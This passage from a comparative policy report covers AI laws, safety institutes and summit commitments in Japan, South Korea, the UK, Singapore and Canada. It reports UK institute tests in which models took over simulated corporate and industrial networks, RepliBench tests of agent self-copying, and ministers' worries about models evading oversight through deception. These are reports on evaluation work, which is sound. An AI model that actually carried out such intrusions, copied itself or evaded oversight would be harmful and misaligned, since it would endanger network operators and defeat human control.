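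Under Article 7, companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business are to "endeavor" to become more efficient through active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. A company that ignores AI arguably falls further short of Article 7 than one that uses it carelessly. Under Article 8, citizens are to endeavor to take an interest in AI.

Suppose a Japanese firm sells hiring software that unfairly rejects women. Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, the government collects information, analyses cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole Cabinet, may also ask the firm for cooperation if it finds this "particularly necessary", but it has no power under the Act to search the firm's offices or order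 it to withdraw the software. The firm may still face legal action under equality and privacy laws, though not under the Act itself.

The Act sets no penalties, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that officials may also publicly disclose information about a company, which can embarrass it. Companies in Japan take official guidance seriously because they expect to deal with the same ministry again. But the country's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to punish a company for ignoring guidance, and a foreign developer with few Japanese customers may not care much about its reputation there.

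According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, lawmakers avoided strict rules and penalties because few Japanese organisations were using AI or investing in it. The second Basic Plan reports that the gap with faster-growing countries had widened by 2025. It also says the government will keep reviewing the Act as agents and more capable models bring more serious risks, so the government may eventually require more than cooperation.

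### South Korea's law: high-impact AI and very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its first article, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines human rights and dignity with national competitiveness. The Act mainly regulates "high-impact" AI, very large models, and AI-generated content, which companies have to label.

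An AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas. These include drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add areas by decree. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that officials count self-driving vehicles as high-impact from Level 4, at which a vehicle can drive without a person ready to take over.

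A company that sells hiring software in South Korea goes through these steps:

1. It checks in advance whether the software is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.
2. If it is, the company sets up plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, and has people supervise the system.
3. It keeps records for five years and publishes the names and contact details of the supervisors, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The EU's Article 14 has no such rule. A named supervisor has a strong personal reason to pay attention, though perhaps also a reason to find another job.
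4. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect the company's premises and records and order it to correct the problem.
5. If the company defies the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, about $21,000, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains.

Step 1 has a large loophole. According to Digital Today, the ministry said in January that it would not treat a system as high-impact if a human intervenes in the final decision, because it considers such a system controllable. A company could therefore avoid the duty to supervise its software properly by having an employee click "confirm" on each rejection. The mammography experiment suggests that the employee would often miss the software's mistakes, and critics of "humanwashing" warned about this incentive. Under the EU's law, software that ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter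 makes the final decision.

The rules on very large models have a different motive. Digital Today reports that they are meant to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. A developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry. This applies only if the model meets all three conditions:

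- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, as in California.
- It uses cutting-edge technology.
- Its risks could broadly and significantly affect people's basic rights.

The risk condition is slightly circular, because someone has to assess the model's risks to find out whether the developer has to assess them. The rules as a whole also fit awkwardly with the national plan, because officials wrote a duty about losing control of AI into a decree while the plan described AI as a means of growth.

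### The first ten months

The ministry has deliberately done little to enforce the Act. It promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, so no fines could come before late January 2027. Until then it investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Kim Kyung-man, the official in charge of AI policy, told reporters that the Act "is not regulation" but a benchmark. In November 2025, civil society groups had already criticised the regulation in the draft decree as "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness (Sangeun Lee, *S. Korea*, 2025).

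Companies have mostly asked what the law means. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that by September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. One complaint concerned invisible watermarks, which companies may use only if they also tell users separately that AI made the content. This leaves little reason to choose them.

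At a seminar in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a more serious gap. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know that an AI assessed them can hardly contest the result. Kang said lawmakers should rule this argument out, but did not claim that the bank would win it. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, also reports Kang's doubts about the human exception. If an employee merely consults an AI score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the decision.

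At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a parliamentary researcher, described the difficulty of supervising AI agents. Checking an agent's work after it has finished may be too late to prevent harm, but if people have to approve every step, there is little point in using an agent. Jeong wants the rules to separate the actions that need approval beforehand from those an agent may take by itself. Such a rule would require real human control, but Jeong also wants lawmakers to study the economic effects before adding any duties.

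The government also favours going slowly. On 6 November the strategy committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. The exceptions include defence, which the Basic Act doesn't cover, and misuse of AI that threatens people's lives or rights. The decision was partly an attempt to bring order to AI lawmaking. Members of the current parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national plan.

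Parliament has since strengthened the part of the Act that promotes AI. Amendments that took effect on 21 July direct public bodies to consider AI products first when purchasing, and support people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### What the safety institutes test

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Its evaluation guide, published that September, covers ten topics, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. These checks suit a company launching a customer-service chatbot, but they would reveal little about whether a model can resist shutdown.

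The second Basic Plan gives the institute the harder task of evaluating the most capable models for threats to national security, particularly their skill at cyberattacks, and collecting information on vulnerabilities and incidents. The Cabinet wants to hire more technical staff and use the results in the ministries' own rules. But the AI Promotion Act doesn't require developers to hand over their models, so the institute depends on their cooperation or on models that anyone can obtain.

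South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, six months after the country hosted the Seoul AI summit. Article 12 of the Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis. In December 2025 the science ministry published a first safety evaluation, of a language model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The testers checked whether the model gave violent or discriminatory answers or helped with weapons or hacking. Earlier that year, both institutes had joined a multinational exercise that tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. South Korean developers above the computing threshold must report on their risks to the ministry, but the Act does not require a test by the institute before release.

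### Do animism and friendly robots explain the wording?

The usual explanation for Japan's language about AI is cultural. In Shinto, Japan's native religion, spirits can inhabit rocks, trees and even tools, so a machine with something like a mind might seem less unnatural than it does to people who grew up with stories like Frankenstein. Japanese popular fiction also has friendly robots, whereas Hollywood's best-known robot of the 1980s, the Terminator, was sent from the future to kill someone. Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics from the 1950s, defends humanity, and Doraemon, a robot cat, helps a schoolboy with his problems.

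If this explanation is right, Japanese people should like robots more than others do. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested this in 2007 by surveying 467 people in seven countries, recruiting about half through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive of all. The sample was small and included many robot-dog enthusiasts, so it can't show what whole nations think, but the result counts against the explanation.

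Because people may not report their real feelings, Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) used a test that measures how quickly people associate robots or humans with pleasant words and with weapons. They compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. Both groups associated pleasant words more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots, although the Japanese staff had far more experience with robots. The researchers concluded that something other than attitudes, possibly including history and religion, explains why Japan uses so many robots.

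An even bigger problem is that culture can't explain when officials use such phrases, though it may help explain why they find them attractive. The Japanese government called AI a tool in 2019 and wrote about collaboration in 2026, but Shinto did not change in between. South Korea's wording moved in the opposite direction. Shinto-style animism is not a natural explanation for its 2007 charter, since more than a quarter of South Koreans described themselves as Christian in the 2015 census. China's State Council also promises human–machine symbiosis, though Shinto is not a Chinese tradition.

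### Ageing explains the welcome better than the laws

The economic explanation is that both countries are running short of workers. Japan's plan lists population decline and labour shortages among the problems that AI should solve, and says AI can help Japan more than other countries "precisely because" its shortages are so serious. In South Korea, where women have on average fewer than one child, Taewon Kim (2025), of a state agency's AI policy team, presented AI as a "key tool" against low growth, falling births and ageing. Governments that need machines to care for the elderly and keep small-town factories open have a reason not to describe them as a threat. Talk of collaboration also reassures the remaining workers that they will keep their jobs.

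This explains both the friendly tone and Japan's shift, since Japan wrote its 2026 plan in response to agents that can do much more of a worker's job than the software of 2019 could. It doesn't explain every choice of words. South Korea has more than twice as many industrial robots per factory worker as Japan, yet its current plan says less about working beside them.

Ageing populations explain the difference between the laws even less, because both countries have them. The way each country makes law seems more relevant. In South Korea, members of parliament proposed 20 AI bills within months of the 2024 session opening, and a subcommittee merged them into one Act. Legislators could borrow from the EU's AI law, which had just entered into force, and the Korean Act's "high-impact" uses overlap heavily with the EU's "high-risk" ones. Outrage that summer over a wave of sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls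 and teachers also made it easy to support labels on AI content. In Japan, the Cabinet drafted the bill, and its main worry was that too few people used AI.

Japan and South Korea both promise "human-centered" AI but adopted very different duties, which counts against the view that framing determines the outcome. Their wording also differs, but the dates don't support the argument that Japan hesitated to regulate AI because it regarded AI as a colleague. Japan's parliament passed its lenient law seven months before the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, when the main official statement on people and AI was still the 2019 one, which calls AI a tool.

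### Framing and score

Japan's current plan combines the coexistence and stewardship framings, and human supremacy appears in a footnote. South Korea's texts since 2020 use a stewardship framing and express an ambition to lead. The table shows each country's strongest commitment on advanced AI, along with South Korea's rule on high-impact systems.

| Commitment | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Score |
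|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's plan, control: develop technical controls such as guardrails | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Japan's plan, evaluation: safety institute evaluates the most capable models | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Japan's Act, oversight: government analyses harmful cases and advises companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| South Korea's Act, control: reduce the risks of very large models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
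| South Korea's Act, evaluation: identify and assess those risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| South Korea's Act, oversight: submit the results to the ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| South Korea's Act, control: human supervision of high-impact AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Japan's score of 3 for oversight is generous, since the duty falls on the government and companies can ignore the advice. South Korea's scores for the most capable models are also generous. They match the EU's because a fine of $21,000 counts for the same point as a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, and South Korea's ministry isn't imposing fines yet. If a coder counted only consequences that a company could face today, each of South Korea's scores would be one point lower until the grace period ends.

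## United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada: public benefit language and state testing of AI

South Korea has a law on very large models but no compulsory state test before release. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most capable models before their public release, though no statute obliges developers to provide them. Singapore and Canada also have safety institutes, and neither has a general AI law. All three governments write mostly about what AI can do for the public, so they can help show whether a state can build serious testing without a grand statement about humans and machines or a law to back it up.

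### British wording, from superpower to safety to growth

The UK's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower" and spread the benefits to every region. This wording combines stewardship with considerable national ambition. The strategy also said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, a machine of broad human-level ability whose aims differ from ours. As a modest follow-up, officials would coordinate their assessments of such risks.

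In March 2023, the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* left AI to existing regulators. In October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. This was the most dramatic language about human control in British policy, but in the same speech Sunak said that the UK would not rush to regulate. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, a government taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing AI.

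Some officials soon thought that AI's dangers were getting too much emphasis. In a UK Parliament committee transcript, a government witness wished they could "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". The committee's chair complained about the taskforce's "continual name changes", and its name later changed once more.

Labour won the 2024 election and in January 2025 adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of them concern computing power, data, skills and getting public services to use AI. One recommends continued support for the institute. A month later, three days after the UK declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. His department called this a "reset" and linked it to the growth plan (DSIT, 2025). Kyle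 argued in a statement to Parliament that none of the promised prosperity was possible without dealing with AI's risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

### What the new name changed

Many people read the renaming as a retreat from safety, and the institute did lose part of its remit. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, and it gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks that the new name was supposed to capture, all of which involve people using AI to do harm: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

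But in the same statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister also raised the possibility of risks "from the models themselves". Ministers had dropped everyday harms but kept this more speculative risk. Two months later the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself onto other computers, which suggests the institute was still worried about control.

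| | AI Safety Institute (November 2023 to February 2025) | AI Security Institute (since February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce it grew out of | About £66 million a year; £240 million in the 2025 spending review |
| Technical staff | Just over 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 in October 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary and patchy at first; pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models by late 2024 | Voluntary; pre-release tests continue |
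| Published tests | Five unnamed models in May 2024, then joint reports with its American counterpart | A trends report drawing on more than 30 models, and cyber evaluations of named models |

The £100 million was a start-up sum, so the table doesn't show a cut. It was also large for the field, given that the American institute began with about $10 million. The new name doesn't explain the longer list of publications, because staff numbers were growing before the change and better models gave the testers more to find. Still, the testing programme didn't shrink when the word "safety" was dropped, which suggests that it hadn't depended on the word.

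This is decent evidence that testing can continue after a government drops the language it used to introduce it, but weaker evidence that testing can start without such language. Sunak founded the institute while talking about humanity losing control of AI, and it would have been harder to get £100 million from the Treasury for a body without a particular emergency to address.

### Can a model take over a company's network?

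The institute's best-known test of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave to a limited group of security researchers. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* describes two kinds of exercise, a simulated attack and "capture the flag" tasks. In the latter, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to reach a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level tasks.

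An intruder has to link many small successes to complete an attack, so tests of single tasks are weak evidence of whether a model could carry one out. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. Human professionals typically need about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

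A newer version of Mythos then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also beat "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that had defeated every earlier model, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The institute took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that the gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

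With only ten attempts, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 would turn up by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos were equally good. The finding that a model could finish at all is more reliable. The network was also small and weakly defended, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos could have broken into a bank's network.

Later test results make that reservation harder to defend. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical"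 rating. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra to customers the month before.

These tests measure how much damage a model could do if it attacked a target, whether at someone's direction or on its own, but not how likely it is to attack on its own. Still, they are specific, repeatable and public, and the American accord has produced nothing comparable.

The government also uses the same kind of model for cyber defence. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, reports that AI helped officials in two pilot programmes find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. State testing can therefore be useful even when it doesn't restrain any developer, because the people who protect a hospital's computers can learn from it what attacks to expect.

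### What the institute cannot do

Suppose an American company gives the institute access to a new model a week before launch, and the testers find that it can shut down a water company. They tell the developer, which thinks its safeguards are good enough and launches on schedule. The institute can then only tell ministers and perhaps the public. In the EU, the Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

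In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described this problem in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee counts ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including no power to obtain a model or halt its deployment, no mandatory incident reporting, and too little control over what developers do with a model internally before release.

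The institute's access to AI models has been uncertain more than once. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that the institute could not get some models for tests that developers had agreed to at Bletchley. Access then improved, but in October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. Some of this work took place at a gathering hosted by the King at a Scottish country house. The effort succeeded, and testers were by then examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a government with a legal right of access would not have needed to spend weeks securing it.

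Narayan also told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This states human supremacy more clearly than anything in the EU's Act, but it is only a request.

There is a reasonable case for leaving things this way. A company may show a technical partner things it would hide from a regulator, such as an early version of a model with its safeguards off, and researchers who would never join an inspectorate have joined the institute. But a tester that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has ever softened a published finding, though the Zero Energy report suggests that any softening has not been severe.

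The larger difficulty is that Britain has little leverage, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and could respond to tough British rules by launching elsewhere first. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith takes this as a warning about regulation, but the UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so the EU's stricter rules could explain at most the four-point difference.

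### The bill that keeps not arriving

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea more vaguely. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government later told a parliamentary committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary, that it would soon consult on proposals, and that it would give the institute a statutory basis. The statutory basis was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so even the promised law might not have compelled anyone to hand over a model.

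More than two years after the manifesto, the UK still has no frontier AI law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, writes that the government is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Ministers have instead begun adding AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses.

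The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. On Smith's much broader reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company relies on its model, and the government could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith also objects that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament had about a day to scrutinise it.

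Both accounts could be accurate, since a broad power can have a modest purpose. The power's practical effect will depend on the secondary legislation. The committee's report, published a month after the amendment, still listed powers over access and deployment as missing, so its members evidently didn't think the clause had solved the problem.

The order of events gives little support to the idea that wording produces law. Ministers talked about losing control in 2023 and about growth in 2025, but passed no AI law in either year. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into other people's systems, they returned to the language of 2023 and tabled a clause within weeks. The break-ins are the obvious cause of both the language and the clause, as they were of the change of vocabulary in Brussels.

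### Singapore: instructions for agents

Singapore called its 2023 national strategy "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World", a clear example of stewardship framing. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, used sterner language on 22 September 2026. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports that Wong wrote in a social media post on joining the Finnish and Norwegian appeal that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". Wong added that effective safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

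Singapore had already published practical advice on how to do this. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which promotes and regulates the digital industry, issued a governance framework for AI agents. A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices would apply it roughly like this:

1. It limits what the agent can reach, for example to approved suppliers and payments below a set amount.
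2. It decides who answers for the agent, and at which points a person must approve an action. Large or irreversible payments are the natural candidates.
3. It tests the agent before use, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. It tells employees what the agent can do and trains them to work with it.

This is close to the rule on prior approval that Jeong Jun-hwa wanted from South Korea's lawmakers. However, the framework is voluntary, so a company can skip all four steps without breaking any rule. It came eight months before Wong's post, so the post can't have inspired it. If anything, Wong was restating in grander words what officials had already told companies to do.

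Singapore's testing programmes are similarly practical. In 2022, Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. In a 2025 pilot, officials paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to learn how to test finished products, such as a hospital's summarising tool. Singapore's university-based safety institute also led part of the multinational test of AI agents that Japan and South Korea joined. The British institute led the part on cyberattacks.

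Most of Singapore's work tests AI products, for example whether a business's chatbot leaks customers' data, while Britain tests the underlying models for dangerous capabilities. A developer's most capable model could easily pass the data-leak test and still be able to take over a network. Testing products is probably the better use of money for a small country that buys most of its AI from abroad, but it leaves Singapore relying on others to find out whether the underlying model is dangerous.

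### Canada: trust as a condition for growth

Canada released its latest national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It comes with more than C$2 billion in spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The money includes a C$500 million fund for growing technology firms and C$30 million for teaching children digital skills. The government also plans large data centres and a public supercomputer.

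The strategy frames AI policy as stewardship, with "trust" as its "north star". One study ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and the strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The strategy treats low trust and low literacy as "the binding constraints" on adoption, and a large part of its remedy is training.

Training will help people who distrust AI because they have never used it. It does less for someone who has read about agents breaking into a health service and concluded that the developers can't control them, because that person may already understand AI well. The British committee also wants people to trust AI so that they will use it, but it thinks managing the risks is the way to build that trust.

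Canada's other theme is sovereignty. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that others could turn AI against Canada if it kept depending on technology it doesn't own. This is the infrastructure sense of "control" that Tran warned about, and it doesn't cover models that ignore instructions.

The strategy's firmest safety commitments cover how the government itself buys and uses AI. It promises high standards of transparency, privacy and accountability, with people "at the centre of decision-making", and says the government will recruit technical staff to help evaluate the systems. Canada's rules in this area were already unusually strict. Since 2020, federal departments have had to assess the impact of automated decision systems on a four-level scale, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

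In dealing with AI developers, Canada relies on research and voluntary promises. A voluntary code from 2023 asks companies with advanced generative AI to test it adversarially, monitor it for harm and keep a record of incidents. In November 2024 the government opened a safety institute with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what Britain spends annually on its own institute. A bill that would have put binding duties on high-impact AI died in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI.

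### Framing and score

All three countries mainly use the stewardship framing. British texts add national ambition and, since the summer, warnings about loss of control. Singapore's prime minister has adopted the language of human supremacy, and Canada's strategy adds sovereignty. The table covers commitments on advanced AI and agents, so it leaves out Canada's rule on automated decisions, which would score 4 or 5 for control.

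| Commitment | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, control: plan how to contain incidents caused by AI agents | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| UK, evaluation: institute tests the most capable models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| UK, oversight: consider how companies should report near misses | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
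| Singapore's framework, control: limit agents' access and require approval at set points | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Singapore's framework, evaluation: test agents before use | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Singapore's framework, oversight: make named people answerable for agents | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Canada's code, control: reduce the risks of advanced systems | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
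| Canada's code, evaluation: adversarial testing | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Canada's code, oversight: monitor for harm and record incidents | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |

The UK scores 3 for evaluation. Its budget earns it one point more than the American accord and the Chinese guidance, but that gap understates the difference. South Korea scores 5 because its law requires developers to assess their own models, yet a British official can describe from direct experience what GPT-6.2 Astra does to a hardened network. However, the UK's score depends on companies that could stop cooperating at any time. If the October clause becomes law and is as broad as Smith fears, the UK could score 5 for evaluation without passing the frontier AI bill it promised.

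## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain's early access to AI models goes back to a promise that developers made in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where the UK hosted the first of four international AI summits. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Governments ended each summit with a non-binding declaration. The last declaration had more than three times as many signatories as the first and no longer mentioned control over AI. Companies made the firmest promises of the series, but many didn't fully keep them.

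| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund |
| Wording on people and AI | "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | "human-centric AI" | AI "for People and the Planet" | AI "made to serve humanity" |
| Risks named | Misuse, "issues of control", cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | A "broad range of risks" | Unreliable information, concentrated markets, energy use | Demands on energy and natural resources |
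| Promises beside it | Testing before release, a science report | Company safety commitments, cooperation between institutes | Agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity | Voluntary charters, guides and platforms |

### Bletchley Park: a warning about control

The United States and China both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories begin with stewardship, expressing a wish for "human-centric" AI. They then warn that the most capable models might do harm through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They thought this harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

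The Bletchley Declaration warns about losing control of AI but does not commit its signatories to keeping control. It mentions human oversight once, in a long list of issues that need to be addressed. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also agreed on an agenda for themselves, which was to identify shared risks and have each country write its own policies to address them.

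Smaller groups made more specific promises. Ten of the countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to cooperate on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to tests before release had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

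The British government also told Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. A draft came out at the Seoul summit, and Bengio presented a new edition in New Delhi, although the summits' intended focus had changed twice by then.

### Seoul: what the companies promised

The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing agreement also signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Its signatories also hoped for a "virtuous cycle between human creativity and the development and use of AI", the closest these four declarations come to the coexistence framing. The declaration does not mention human control or oversight. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China refrained from signing but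 returned for the Paris summit.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more direct in a separate statement, listed in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They worried that models might help people build biological or chemical weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for these severe risks, and the UK government presented the agreement as a first. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold.

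Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most detailed promises of the summit series. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The total had reached twenty by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

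Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that has built a very capable model should do the following:

1. It assesses the severe risks before deploying the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would consider intolerable, and explains how it chose them. A threshold might be that the model gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon.
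3. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the threshold, including security for the files that make up an unreleased model.
4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches the threshold. If no safeguard brings the risk down far enough, it doesn't develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It assigns people and money to this work and tells the public how it is going, except where that would increase the risk or give away too many trade secrets.

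Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit. Step 4 is unusual for a voluntary text because it sets a condition under which a company must stop. The White House accord of 2026 has no such condition, although five of its six signatories were among the original sixteen in Seoul. Step 2 is the weak point because it lets the developer set the limit, as the EU's Code later did.

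### How far the companies kept their word

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracked the promises, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had left at least one part unmet by the deadline. This is a strict standard, because a company with a decent framework fails if a single element is missing.

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Six months later the number had not changed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. Chinese officials were urging control of AI at the UN throughout this period, but this evidently did not lead any of the three to publish a framework.

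In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Low marks are partly to be expected when a young industry is judged by standards written for nuclear engineers. The researchers graded only documents, so a company may be more careful in practice than its paperwork suggests. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the technology is the weakest excuse for low marks and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

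Several findings bear directly on what the companies had promised in Seoul:

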